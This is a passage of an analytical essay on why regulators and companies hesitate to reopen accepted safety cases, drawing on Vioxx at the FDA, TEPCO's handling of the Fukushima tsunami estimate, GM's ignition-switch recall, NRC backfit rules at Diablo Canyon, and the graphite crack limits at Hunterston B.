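Graham worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, which studied medicines already on sale. The power to act against those medicines belonged to the Office of New Drugs, which had approved them. Graham called this "an inherent conflict of interest" and said that the staff who approved drugs usually reacted to new dangers with denial.

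Graham's main evidence was the FDA's response to his study of Vioxx, which used records from the health care provider Kaiser Permanente. Compared with patients on a rival drug, Celebrex, those on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of heart attack or sudden death, and those on lower doses had 1.5 times. In August 2004 he drafted a conference poster concluding that nobody should take the high dose. By his account, the director of the Office of New Drugs suggested that he change the conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against that dose. On 22 September, a manager from the director's side asked why he had studied the question at all, since the agency had already changed the label. A senior manager in Graham's own office called the study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September.

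Kweder described the same events as ordinary scientific review. In her written statement, she said that colleagues had questions about the study's design and pointed out that the label already limited the high dose to short-term use, and that Graham then revised his conclusions voluntarily. When a senator suggested that her office prevented safety staff from doing their work, she replied that this was "not the FDA I know". But she confirmed that the Office of New Drugs made the final decisions, and said she had no objection to an independent safety office.

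Both accounts could be largely true. The managers may have sincerely believed that the 2002 label had dealt with the problem. If so, their response was closer to commitment than to concealment to protect their reputation. The request to change the conclusion, as Graham describes it, is harder to defend because the agency's existing policy is not evidence about a drug.

Officials' conduct after the withdrawal fits the reputational explanation better. Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, called Graham's research "junk science", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The group also cites a newspaper report that Galson contacted editors at *The Lancet* while the journal was considering the study. By then the FDA had no decision to make about Vioxx and no label to negotiate, but its record was still in question. Galson may also have believed the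 study was poor.

Graham also complained that the approving office treated a drug as safe until somebody showed with 95 per cent certainty that it was not. He compared this to leaving an umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 80 per cent. The comparison is loose, because a standard statistical test limits how often a harmless drug would look dangerous by chance, not the probability that a particular drug is harmful. His practical objection is still a good one, because an agency that applies a fixed standard of proof ignores how much harm it could prevent and how easily.

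Two outside reviews supported parts of Graham's account. *Drug Safety* (2006), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the safety office served mainly as a consultant, that the FDA had no clear criteria for when to act, and that managers did not systematically track what happened to the safety office's recommendations. California Healthline's *FDA Postmarket Rx Safety Surveillance Insufficient, GAO Finds* reported that some staff felt their recommendations fell into a "black hole". These failings could delay action even without any concern for reputation.

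The FDA had asked for the second review. According to In Vivo's *Drug Safety Reform*, the FDA hoped it would relieve pressure in Congress to separate safety reviews from approvals. The review, the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), was released in September 2006. It recommended that the two offices share authority over safety actions after approval, and that a safety specialist join each team reviewing a new drug. It also said that a newly discovered danger does not prove that someone made a mistake in approving the drug, since trials before approval cannot reveal everything. If the public accepted this, admitting a problem would hurt the FDA's reputation less, just as an error hurts an assessor's reputation less when skilled colleagues often make the same one.

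The FDA adopted some of the recommendations. It had already created a Drug Safety Oversight Board, and Formulary Watch described plans to put a safety manager in each drug review office, set up a tracking system, and give the safety office a clear role in approvals and label changes. According to HHS, the FDA's parent department, Congress gave the agency more money and new powers over drug safety in September 2007. These included the power to order label changes for safety reasons, which addressed the obstacle that had delayed the Vioxx label.

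Shared authority came more slowly. The FDA blamed a lack of funding, but GAO rejected that explanation, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*. The Institute of Medicine's committee also warned that a separate safety centre might become necessary if the reforms fell short. Evidence that the old arrangement had a conflict of interest would not show that separate reviewers reopen cases sooner.

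### When reputation favours acting quickly

Approving offices do not always defend their approvals. After the Vioxx withdrawal, a committee of experts advised that Bextra, another COX-2 inhibitor the FDA had approved, could stay on sale with a prominent warning. *Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trials, recounts that the FDA nevertheless asked its maker, Pfizer, to withdraw it. Bextra could also cause serious skin reactions, so the decision may have been right on the evidence. But six months after Vioxx, the agency also had much more to lose from another slow response than from admitting that it had approved a second dangerous drug.

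There is similar evidence from enforcement. In *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013) measured how long two FDA divisions took to issue warning letters to companies. Nearly all the criticism of these divisions was that they did too little. They sent letters faster when coverage of the FDA's work to protect consumers became more critical and more slowly when it became more favourable, but only when press coverage was relatively intense. In a warning letter, though, the agency accuses a company and usually admits nothing about its own judgement. The study therefore shows that reputation can speed up enforcement, but not that criticism would make an agency reverse its own approval.

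Acting quickly can also do harm. Amid the alarm over the Vioxx withdrawal, researchers stopped ADAPT, a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs for preventing Alzheimer's disease, before its planned end. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, argued that stopping early left data that nobody could interpret reliably. An agency or company afraid of looking slow may act before its evidence has passed the reopening threshold and destroy the chance of getting better evidence.

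A regulator's delay can also become embarrassing when another regulator acts first, because outsiders can compare the two, as they did when other countries grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA. But this pressure does not always work. According to Graham, the diabetes drug Rezulin, which could cause fatal liver failure, left the British market in December 1997 but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000. For those 27 months, the FDA relied on risk-management measures that he considered useless.

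Concern for reputation is most likely to keep a case closed when outsiders cannot see the evidence, the harm has another plausible explanation, and a reversal would look like an admission of carelessness. After a visible accident, people will ask about the original decision whatever the regulator does, so the regulator protects itself best by acting before anyone can accuse it of hiding the problem. A reversal is also easier when nobody could have had the new evidence earlier, because the people who accepted the case can say that the facts have changed. The APPROVe trial let Merck say this, whereas the earlier VIGOR trial had left room to argue that naproxen or the high dose explained the results.

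### How long safety actions take

The dates in GAO's case studies, together with those for Vioxx, show how long some dangerous drugs stayed on sale in the United States.

| Drug | Approval | Withdrawal | Time on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bextra (pain) | November 2001 | April 2005 | 3 years 5 months |
| Baycol (high cholesterol) | June 1997 | August 2001 | 4 years 2 months |
| Vioxx (pain) | May 1999 | September 2004 | 5 years 4 months |
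| Propulsid (heartburn) | July 1993 | March 2000 | 6 years 8 months |

GAO warned against generalising from its cases, which it chose because they involved serious safety problems. Time on sale is also a poor measure of reluctance, because a drug may be used for years before anyone can detect a rare injury it causes. A regulator that withdraws the drug a month after that has not been slow. The time between strong evidence and action is a better measure. The Vioxx label was changed 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results and 14 months after its advisers met.

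Withdrawals are also too rare to compare easily. Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that the FDA's withdrawal rate had held steady for decades at 2.7 per cent of approved drugs, and *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* puts the share at about 4 per cent. A steady rate suggests that the FDA had not become more careless about approvals, but it doesn't measure how promptly the agency acted. To measure the effect of reputation, researchers would need to establish when the evidence against each of many drugs became strong, including drugs that only received new warnings. They could then compare delays when the approving office made the decision with delays when someone else did.

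## Legal risk and rules that protect past approvals

An official who reverses a drug approval risks embarrassment. A company that investigates a possible danger also risks creating evidence against itself. If its study confirms the danger and someone is hurt before the company acts, the injured person's lawyer can use the study to prove that the company knew. Managers who foresee this may prefer not to investigate.

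The law can also keep a case closed more directly, by making an approval hard to change even if nobody fears a lawsuit. Engineers may report strong evidence against a design, but to change its approval the regulator may still have to meet a test that did not apply when it first considered the design.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) started the six reactors of its Fukushima Daiichi plant between 1971 and 1979. The buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, which was supposed to keep them dry. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022) reports that in February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose members included TEPCO researchers, published a method for calculating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. The method included no tsunami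 source in the ocean trench off Fukushima.

In July, the government's Earthquake Research Committee published a long-term assessment of the same coast. It concluded that an earthquake like the one that caused the 1896 Meiji Sanriku tsunami could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. It put the chance of such an earthquake somewhere along the trench within 30 years at about 20 per cent. The committee later graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, or "slightly low".

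In September 2006, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, told operators to check existing plants against new guidelines, which covered tsunamis that were very unlikely but could reasonably be expected during a plant's life. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* reconstructs TEPCO's response from evidence in later trials. Around December 2007, TEPCO's civil engineers decided to adopt the 2002 assessment. A subsidiary then calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres on the south-east side of the site and leave water about 2.6 metres deep beside the Unit 4 reactor building. The engineers began studying a breakwater and a seawall.

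On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the assessment, and TEPCO would keep its old tsunami height until the results arrived. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto expected the research to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because he knew of no technical material that contradicted the assessment. Their group manager saw the decision as "buying time". Another manager, who had opposed protection against such a high wave, told prosecutors that he had no particular scientific grounds for his opposition.

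The decision then became a reason for further delay. In July 2009, the group manager consulted a colleague responsible for the seismic design of equipment. The colleague asked whether he could really expect busy manufacturers to work on a problem when the water level was undetermined. TEPCO had not set the level because it had sent the question away for study. Management also turned down the engineers' proposal for a joint team to plan protective measures.

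The Asahi's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that TEPCO's chairman and president learned at a meeting in February 2009 that a tsunami of about 14 metres could hit the plant. On 3 March 2011, TEPCO staff asked the officials preparing a new edition of the assessment to soften a passage about past tsunamis, and a revised draft of 8 March softened it. Three days later, an earthquake far larger than the one in the assessment sent a tsunami over the site. The water was up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings and disabled the emergency power supply, and three reactors melted down.

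### How far lawsuits explain the delay

After interviewing 1,167 people, the National Diet of Japan's commission concluded in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) that TEPCO believed new safety regulations would have interfered with running its plants and "weakened their stance in potential lawsuits". The commission considered these concerns enough to explain why TEPCO opposed new rules and drew out negotiations. It found the same concerns behind the industry's lobbying from 2010 against rules on severe accidents.

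A new rule could help residents suing to stop a reactor, because they could argue that the government now considered the old protection inadequate. Such lawsuits seem a more plausible worry than compensation claims after an accident. Under Japanese law, a nuclear operator must compensate victims whether or not it was negligent, so proof that TEPCO knew of the danger would add little to a resident's claim. Such proof would matter much more to shareholders suing the executives and to prosecutors.

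TEPCO was also unable to bear the full cost of a disaster. A judge in the Supreme Court of Japan case noted that operators had to arrange insurance or deposits of 120 billion yen per site, and that the state had provided about 10 trillion yen in assistance after the accident. The required cover was about 1 per cent of that assistance. Even without any concern about lawsuits, TEPCO would therefore have needed stronger evidence than the public would have to justify reopening the safety case.

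The parliamentary finding is about TEPCO's general resistance to regulation, so it is weak evidence of why Muto made his decision in July 2008. Okuyama mainly blames the gap between the tsunami specialists and the reactor engineers who outranked them. Masao Yoshida, the department's head, later called himself "almost an amateur" on the subject. Staff also had to build informal agreement before they could raise a proposal, sometimes in the smoking room. The regulator had its own reasons for going along with the industry, since it had committed itself to the idea that the plants were safe. It even asked operators to write the justification when it told them they need not plan for a total loss of power.

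There is better evidence of legal caution after the accident. TEPCO published an internal investigation in June 2012, and *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) reports that it was publicly criticised for avoiding responsibility. When a TEPCO engineer, Takafumi Anegawa, began a franker account, colleagues objected that it would "sell out" former executives who might become defendants. TEPCO published it anyway in March 2013, but it left out the details of the 2008 and 2009 decisions. Prosecutors had found those details by 2013, but the public learned of them only when engineers testified in court from 2017. Litigation produced the best record of what happened, though it may also have discouraged candour at TEPCO.

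### The courts' views of the 2002 assessment

Japanese courts have disagreed for years about whether the assessment was reliable enough to require action. CNIC's *News Watch*, the bulletin of an anti-nuclear group, traces the criminal case and the shareholders' lawsuit. Newsday reported the final acquittals, and Nuclear Engineering International reported the reversal of the shareholders' award.

| Ruling | Question | View of the 2002 assessment | Result |
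|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, September 2019 | Were three executives criminally negligent? | Doubtful that it was objectively reliable | Acquitted |
| Sendai High Court, September 2020 | Should the state have ordered protection? | Made a tsunami above site level foreseeable by the end of 2002 | State liable |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | The same | Majority decided on other grounds; one dissenting judge found it reliable | State not liable |
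| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Did executives fail in their duty to TEPCO? | Had "considerable scientific reliability" | Four ordered to pay 13.3 trillion yen |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Were two executives criminally negligent? | Did not show a realistic possibility of a huge tsunami | Acquittals final |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Did executives fail in their duty to TEPCO? | Deserved respect but did not clearly oblige TEPCO to act | Award overturned |

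The 2022 ruling in the state's favour was about causation. The majority reasoned that an order would probably have led TEPCO to build a seawall against the estimated tsunami. That wall would have protected mainly the south-east side, but the real tsunami also came over the east side. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that many experts had considered the competing theories before approving the assessment, and that nuclear safety rules were meant to cover rare events despite scientific uncertainty. One judge in the majority still found both TEPCO and the state "excessively slow".

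In the shareholders' case, the Tokyo District Court thought TEPCO could have made the main buildings and equipment watertight in about two years, and called the request for further study a "failure to take action". According to Todaii News, the High Court considered a much more drastic step, stopping the reactors while TEPCO built defences, and concluded that the assessment did not necessarily create a legal duty to do this. The shareholders' lawyer said he would appeal.

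A court can reasonably refuse to convict someone on evidence that should still reopen a safety case. The assessment's 20 per cent chance of an earthquake in 30 years is about 0.74 per cent a year. If one in four of these earthquakes flooded Fukushima Daiichi badly enough to damage a reactor core, the risk of core damage would be about 1 in 540 a year. A sceptic who gave the assessment only a 10 per cent chance of being right would still get 1 in 5,400, which is above the international goal Miura cited for existing reactors of at most 1 in 10,000 a year from all causes.

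The one-in-four figure is a guess, but the sceptic's answer would miss the goal unless that figure were nearly halved. TEPCO therefore had good reason to question whether the plant was safe enough while the research went on. Waiting for the results before building a large seawall might also have been reasonable. Waiting without any interim measure is much harder to defend, and that part of the delay fits the definition of lock-in. This judgement holds even though the real tsunami might have defeated the defences TEPCO was considering.

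### General Motors and the words to avoid

Legal caution is easier to see in the records of General Motors (GM), which recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014 because of a faulty ignition switch. In models such as the Chevrolet Cobalt, the key could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, which stopped the engine and cut power to the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer hired by GM's board to investigate, found in his May 2014 report that an engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, had approved the switch in 2002 although it turned too easily to meet GM's specification. Other engineers classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue, partly because they did not realise that it disabled the airbags.

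Valukas also described a 2008 GM training presentation on how to write about safety. It advised staff to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". It also listed dozens of words to avoid, including "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus". Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

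Some of this advice has a sensible basis, since an engineer who calls a car a deathtrap before testing it may mislead a jury as well as colleagues. But "defect" is the term that triggers a carmaker's legal duties, and "does not perform to design" could describe a fault as minor as a loose cup holder. If engineers use such vague phrases, a manager reading hundreds of reports will find it harder to pick out the one that contradicts a safety claim. If they keep no notes, the next investigator has to start again.

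A change to the switch probably delayed the recall more than the advice on wording did. In 2006, DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number. Investigators later saw that newer cars had fewer airbag failures but could not work out why. In 2013, an engineer hired by the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt in 2010, compared old and new switches and found the difference. The family's lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with it when he testified under oath that April. GM still took until February 2014 to begin the recall.

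GM's lawyers settled claims one at a time, often confidentially, although outside lawyers had warned that juries might award punitive damages. But the legal staff also called a meeting in 2011 that led to a new engineering investigation. Valukas found no evidence that any employee had knowingly traded safety against cost. In 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges that it had concealed the defect from its regulator. GM had initially linked 13 deaths to the switch, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124.

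### Later repairs as evidence

In US law, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to reduce one reason for leaving a danger alone, the fear that fixing it will be used as evidence of fault. Under the rule, an injured person may not use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If a shop mends a broken step after a customer falls, for example, the customer cannot present the repair as an admission that the step was dangerous. The rule also covers design changes and new warnings.

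The protection has several gaps. One is that it covers only measures taken after the injury in question, so under the federal rule GM's 2006 switch could have been used as evidence in a case about Melton's death four years later. (Her family sued in a Georgia state court, where state rules applied.) This gap matters a great deal for products already in use, because a company that improves new cars but leaves old ones on the road creates evidence that anyone later injured by an old one can use.

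A court may also admit a repair for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes that. The rule limits what a jury may hear, so opposing lawyers can usually still obtain the documents. Many federal courts also admit investigations carried out after an accident, because they consider studying a danger different from fixing it. A repair is therefore often better protected than the study that showed it was necessary. The company can ask its lawyers to direct the study, which may keep their communications confidential, though not the underlying facts. The engineers who need the findings may then have trouble seeing them.

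### When a company does better to look

Ignorance is not a complete defence either. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, which many courts follow, supports liability when a seller fails to warn about a substantial risk that it knew or "reasonably should" have known of. The risk must be serious enough to justify the burden of warning, and the seller must be able to reach the people in danger. But the summary generally imposes liability for failing to recall a product only when a law or regulator requires a recall. A federal statute requires this for cars. A manufacturer that determines that a defect affects safety must notify the regulator within five working days and remedy the defect free of charge. A company can postpone this duty by postponing the determination, and AI developers may be able to delay their reporting duties in the same way.

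Suppose a carmaker suspects a defect. If the defect is real and the company investigates, it will pay 50 million for a recall and 100 million to people already injured, who can now prove their claims. If it does not investigate and someone else exposes the defect, it will pay the same 100 million, another 60 million for later injuries, and 150 million in punitive damages and fines. If nobody exposes the defect, it will pay nothing. Investigating therefore costs 150 million, while not investigating costs, on average, 310 million multiplied by the chance of exposure. A company that cares only about money will investigate if it thinks that chance is above 48 per cent.

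If nobody has been injured yet, the figures fall to 50 million and 210 million, and the company will investigate if the chance of exposure is above 24 per cent. Companies are therefore likely to fear creating evidence most when a product has already hurt people and outsiders would struggle to connect the injuries. Liability for failing to warn is a stronger reason to investigate when most of the harm is still to come and someone else, such as a regulator with its own data, can detect it. A company can also misjudge the chance of exposure. GM probably did not expect a family's expert to take apart two switches and compare the springs.

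The calculation also suggests why a company is worst off if it investigates, confirms the defect and leaves the cars on the road. It has created proof that can be used against it, and it still faces claims for later injuries. Lawyers who advise engineers to be careful about what they write are right about that risk, but a prompt recall would also reduce it.

### US rules on changing an approved reactor

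In the Fukushima litigation, the Japanese government also argued that the minister had lacked the power to use an ordinary safety order to correct a reactor's basic design, which the original permit had settled. Miura rejected this argument because scientific knowledge was bound to develop after the permit was issued. In 2012, parliament gave a new regulator express power to order changes when a plant no longer meets the criteria for its permit.

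The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require changes to plants it has already approved, but its own rules restrict this power. A backfit is a change to an approved plant, design or operating procedure that results from a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. Under section 50.109 of its regulations, the NRC may normally require a backfit only if an analysis shows that it would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost, including the cost of any time the plant spends shut down.

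The NRC can skip this analysis only if a change is needed to bring a plant into compliance with its licence or existing rules, if it is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, or if the NRC is redefining what adequate protection means. When adequate protection is at stake, the NRC must require the change whatever it costs. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let the agency weigh costs in those cases too.

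The general test resembles the comparison of costs and avoidable losses that determines when a safety case is worth reopening, but its result depends heavily on how analysts treat new evidence. Suppose a plant has 20 years left to run, a severe accident would cost 20 billion dollars, and the accepted estimate of its probability is 1 in 20,000 a year. A modification would halve the risk for 30 million dollars. Its expected benefit is 10 million, so the NRC could not require it. Now suppose new data give a 30 per cent chance that the risk is ten times higher. An analyst who keeps using the most likely estimate will still put the benefit at 10 million, and the modification will fail the test, while one who weights both possibilities will get 37 million, and it will pass.

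The exception for compliance is narrow. It was meant for cases where somebody had omitted something or got a fact wrong. In 2015, NRC staff told the operator Exelon that valves at its Byron and Braidwood plants did not comply with the rules, although the agency had accepted the same analysis years earlier. Exelon appealed and won in 2016, because the NRC's managers concluded that the staff had changed their view of what the rules required.

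Section 52.63 gives stronger protection to a certified design, which the NRC approves once so that many plants can use it. The agency can change the certified information only through a new rulemaking and only on listed grounds. These include ensuring adequate protection, bringing the design into compliance with the rules in force when it was certified, correcting material errors, and achieving a substantial safety gain that justifies the cost. When a company applies to build a plant of that design, the NRC treats what it decided during certification as settled.

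A third rule, section 2.326, covers motions to present new evidence after a licensing hearing has closed its record. The motion must be timely, though a judge may excuse lateness if the issue is exceptionally grave. It must also raise a significant safety or environmental issue, show that the new evidence would probably have changed the result, and include sworn statements from qualified experts. In the earlier example of the faulty valve, a 42 per cent chance of error easily justified reopening the safety case. It would probably not be enough here, because the people bringing the motion must show that the outcome would likely change before they get a hearing.

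Recent policy has favoured finality. In 2025, the NRC extended the life of a design certification from 15 years to 40, so the AP1000 design, first certified in 2006, keeps its protection until 2046. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. The order called for a streamlined hearing process and stringent thresholds for demanding design changes once construction has begun. The tests described in this section are the ones that governed the disputes over Diablo Canyon.

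### New faults at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon is a two-reactor plant on the Californian coast, owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Construction was under way in the early 1970s when geologists reported the Hosgri fault a few kilometres offshore. PG&E had designed the plant to shut down safely after shaking of 0.4 g, or 40 per cent of the acceleration of gravity. The company re-evaluated and strengthened the plant for a Hosgri earthquake of 0.75 g, using some less conservative calculation methods.

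The plant's early history shows that a closed record can be reopened. In 1980, an NRC appeal board agreed to hear new evidence from the previous year's earthquake in California's Imperial Valley. After examining the data, the board upheld the seismic design in 1981. Later that year, PG&E discovered that engineers had used the wrong drawings for part of the seismic analysis, in effect analysing a mirror image of the plant. The NRC suspended the new low-power licence within weeks. It acted much faster on an error measured against requirements that everyone accepted than on a dispute about the requirements themselves.

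In 2008, scientists identified another fault, the Shoreline, about 600 metres from the reactors. PG&E reported in 2011 that the Shoreline and two other nearby faults could produce shaking above 0.4 g but below 0.75 g. Michael Peck, then the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant, argued that PG&E had compared these faults with the wrong standard, because passing the Hosgri evaluation did not show that the equipment would pass under the stricter methods that applied to the 0.4 g earthquake. He thought the reactors should shut down until PG&E showed that they met the original standard or obtained an amended licence.

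NRC managers disagreed, and in 2012 they told PG&E to treat the Shoreline fault as a lesser case covered by the Hosgri evaluation. Peck filed a formal dissent in 2013. An internal panel rejected it in 2014, finding no immediate safety concern, and the agency's executive director turned down his appeal that September.

The backfit rule explains only part of this outcome. Peck was asking the NRC to enforce the existing licence as he understood it, which would have fallen under the compliance exception. The managers read the licence differently, so the exception did not help him. Section 52.63 was irrelevant because Diablo Canyon does not use a certified design. Peck could not use section 2.326 either, because he was an inspector rather than a party to a hearing, and the original licensing hearings had ended decades earlier. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the NRC had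 in effect amended the licence without offering the public a hearing, but a licensing board ruled against the group in 2015. Outsiders could still petition the agency to take enforcement action, but courts rarely review a refusal.

The managers reasonably argued that if the plant could withstand 0.75 g, weaker shaking from a closer fault was unlikely to destroy it. However, a fault can be more dangerous at some frequencies than its peak acceleration suggests. Peck also had a strong argument about procedure, that the stricter of two standards offers little protection if a regulator can choose the more lenient one after new evidence appears.

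The NRC did reopen the question after Fukushima, when it required every US plant to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards. PG&E submitted its new seismic figures for Diablo Canyon in 2015 and a fuller risk study in 2018, and the NRC concluded in 2019 that the plant needed no further changes. By then, 11 years had passed since the fault was discovered, and the reactors had run for most of that time. The case looks more like a slow reopening than lock-in, unless the risk study was badly wrong.

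### The case for finality

A reactor costs billions of dollars, and its owner earns the money back over decades. If the NRC could demand changes whenever its staff revised an opinion, lenders would charge more or refuse to lend, and some plants that were safe enough would never open. It also seems unfair to make a company pay for changes when it followed an interpretation that the regulator approved. Modifications can introduce new faults, and a plant's engineers can work on only a limited number of problems at once.

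Finality also protects the hearing process from weak claims. Opponents of a plant can gain from delay even if their evidence is poor, so requiring expert support before reopening a record has a clear purpose. The Imperial Valley hearing took about a year and left the conclusion unchanged. One such hearing may be worthwhile, but ten in a row could keep a plant from opening even if no one had shown that it was dangerous.

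These arguments are strongest for small improvements to a plant that is already safe enough. In principle, the exception for adequate protection exempts everything more serious from the cost test. But the NRC has never defined adequate protection by a number, and it generally presumes that a plant that complies with the rules provides it. When new evidence suggests that the rules rest on an outdated hazard estimate, this presumption depends on the estimate in dispute. Somebody at the agency has to decide that protection is no longer adequate, and the exception sets no deadline for considering the question.

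The years before Fukushima show how slowly regulators can act on new evidence about approved plants. While reviewing applications for new reactor sites, the NRC staff noticed that the estimated earthquake hazard at existing plants in the central and eastern United States had increased. They opened a generic study in 2005, and it was still unfinished when the tsunami struck in 2011. A year later, the NRC ordered all plants to prepare for the loss of their normal power and cooling after an extreme natural event. It justified the order on the grounds of adequate protection rather than a cost analysis. No American reactor had changed in the meantime, but the commissioners had seen the damage such an event could cause.

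The commissioners were less willing to use the exception for the recalculated hazards. In January 2019, they voted three to two to drop a proposed general requirement that plants protect their emergency equipment against the new earthquake and flood estimates. The majority held that the staff had not justified the requirement under the backfit rule, and left the agency to deal with each plant separately.

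## Arrangements meant to keep an accepted case open

Anyone who wants the NRC to require a change to an approved reactor usually has to show first that the change is worth its cost. That takes time and evidence, and it may mean saying that an earlier decision was wrong. Regulators and companies have tried four ways of making re-examination depend less on someone volunteering to make that case: reviews at fixed dates, limits written in advance, approvals that depend on a later study, and reviewers who took no part in the original decision.

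### Reviews at fixed dates

The Nimrod team had little time to re-examine a finished safety case while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. A fixed review date helps because managers have to find staff for the review whether or not anyone suspects a problem. It also lets an engineer raise a doubt as part of the routine, without accusing colleagues of a mistake.

British nuclear licensees carry out a periodic safety review of each facility, normally at least every ten years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects them to compare the facility with current standards, check that the safety documents still match it, and judge whether the facility will stay safe until the next review or the end of its life. ONR's guide lists ten topics for the review, including the actual condition of equipment, ageing, experience at other plants and safety culture. Licensees should also look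 at recommendations from earlier reviews that they have not yet carried out.

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, offshore operators must thoroughly review a safety case within five years of its acceptance and at least every five years after that. The regulator can order an extra review at any time. *Thorough Reviews*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the purpose as confidence that the case "continues to be fundamentally sound". For floating installations, HSE (2025) also looks for arrangements to make sure that the review covers ageing.

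The risk is that people leave a challenge until the next scheduled review. If everyone does this, and challenges are equally likely to appear at any point in the cycle, the average wait will be five years in a ten-year cycle and two and a half years in the five-year offshore cycle. ONR tells licensees to act immediately on a major shortfall, even if the review is unfinished. But somebody has to recognise the shortfall as major, and a scheduled review is a respectable reason to put off lesser doubts. A licensee can also ask to postpone the review if it can justify the delay. Some licensees review different topics in different years of the decade, which shortens some of the waits.

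Copying the last review is harder to detect. A team facing a deadline can save months by updating the dates in the previous document and checking that its references still exist. ONR warns that a review should not be "simply an assertion of the safety of extant processes and procedures". Its guidance repeats Haddon-Cave's complaints that safety cases for old aircraft were compiled by searching decades-old design papers and ignored the effects of age, and that audits checked the process rather than the substance. Offshore operators have to send the regulator only a summary with the results, so an inspector may need to ask for more to see whether anyone did new work.

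A copied review makes an old conclusion look newly tested, which in one respect is worse than no review. The share of reviews that lead to a modification, a tighter limit or a closure would therefore be a better measure of their quality than the share that finish on time.

### Crack limits at Hunterston B

A ten-year cycle would have been too slow for the Hunterston B nuclear power station in Scotland. Inspectors first found a certain kind of crack in the ordinary bricks of one reactor in October 2015, and by March 2018 the reactor had more cracks than its safety case allowed. The reactor was stopped because it had passed a limit that the operator, EDF Energy, had written down beforehand. Such a limit leaves less room for the biased judgement that Schultze and colleagues found in their experiments.

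The station had two gas-cooled reactors, Reactor 3 and Reactor 4. Each core was a stack of about 3,000 graphite bricks, locked together by keys and slots, with channels for the fuel and 81 control rods. The rods shut the reactor down by dropping into the core. Decades of radiation make graphite shrink, and late in a reactor's life the bricks crack from top to bottom. A few cracked bricks do little harm, but if enough crack and open up, the channels could bend and the rods might jam, especially in an earthquake.

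In early 2018, Reactor 3's safety case contained two limits. EDF's analysis found that the core could function with 700 cracked bricks, a limit the company called the damage tolerance level. To leave a margin, EDF also set an operational allowance of 350, which it did not intend to exceed.

Before an inspection in March 2018, EDF also told the regulator how it would respond to different results. According to ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019), Reactor 3 would need a new safety case before restarting if inspectors found more than 13 new cracked bricks in a representative set of channels. They found 25. Fourteen had cracked in the way EDF expected, but the other 11 had cracked because a crack in another brick had opened, an effect that EDF's forecasting model did not include.

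The results met most of the other criteria, so without the written rule EDF could have argued that they were broadly as expected. EDF's *Hunterston B Update* (2018) said that cracks were appearing at a "slightly higher rate than modelled" and that the reactor could return to operation but would stay shut while EDF revised the safety case. ONR later wrote that EDF had "significantly under predicted" the number of cracked bricks.

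That summer, EDF inspected another 38 channels close to known cracks and found 70 fully cracked bricks in 26 of them. *Cracks in Hunterston nuclear reactor predicted to rise to 1,000*, by the Scottish investigative news site The Ferret, gives an estimate of 377 cracks in the whole core when the reactor closed. EDF was 99.9 per cent confident that the true number did not exceed 505. The inspections also showed that some bricks might eventually split into three or more pieces and that cracking could release graphite debris, which might block the flow of coolant to the fuel. EDF had considered bricks splitting like this eight years earlier, but the accepted case did not explicitly justify running the reactor with such bricks.

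When EDF inspected Reactor 4, which had been used less, in October 2018, the cautious estimate was 319 cracked bricks. In August 2019, the regulator let it run for about four months under a new case that doubled the allowance to 700 and raised the tolerance level to 1,331. ONR (2019) said that the reactor's longer-term condition "remains uncertain" and that EDF would have to justify any further operation.

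Reactor 3 stayed shut until after 27 August 2020, when the regulator allowed it to run for about six months. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) explains that EDF had dropped the operational allowance. EDF forecast up to 781 cracked bricks by the end of the six months, more than twice the old allowance, and compared that figure directly with the tolerance level of 1,331.

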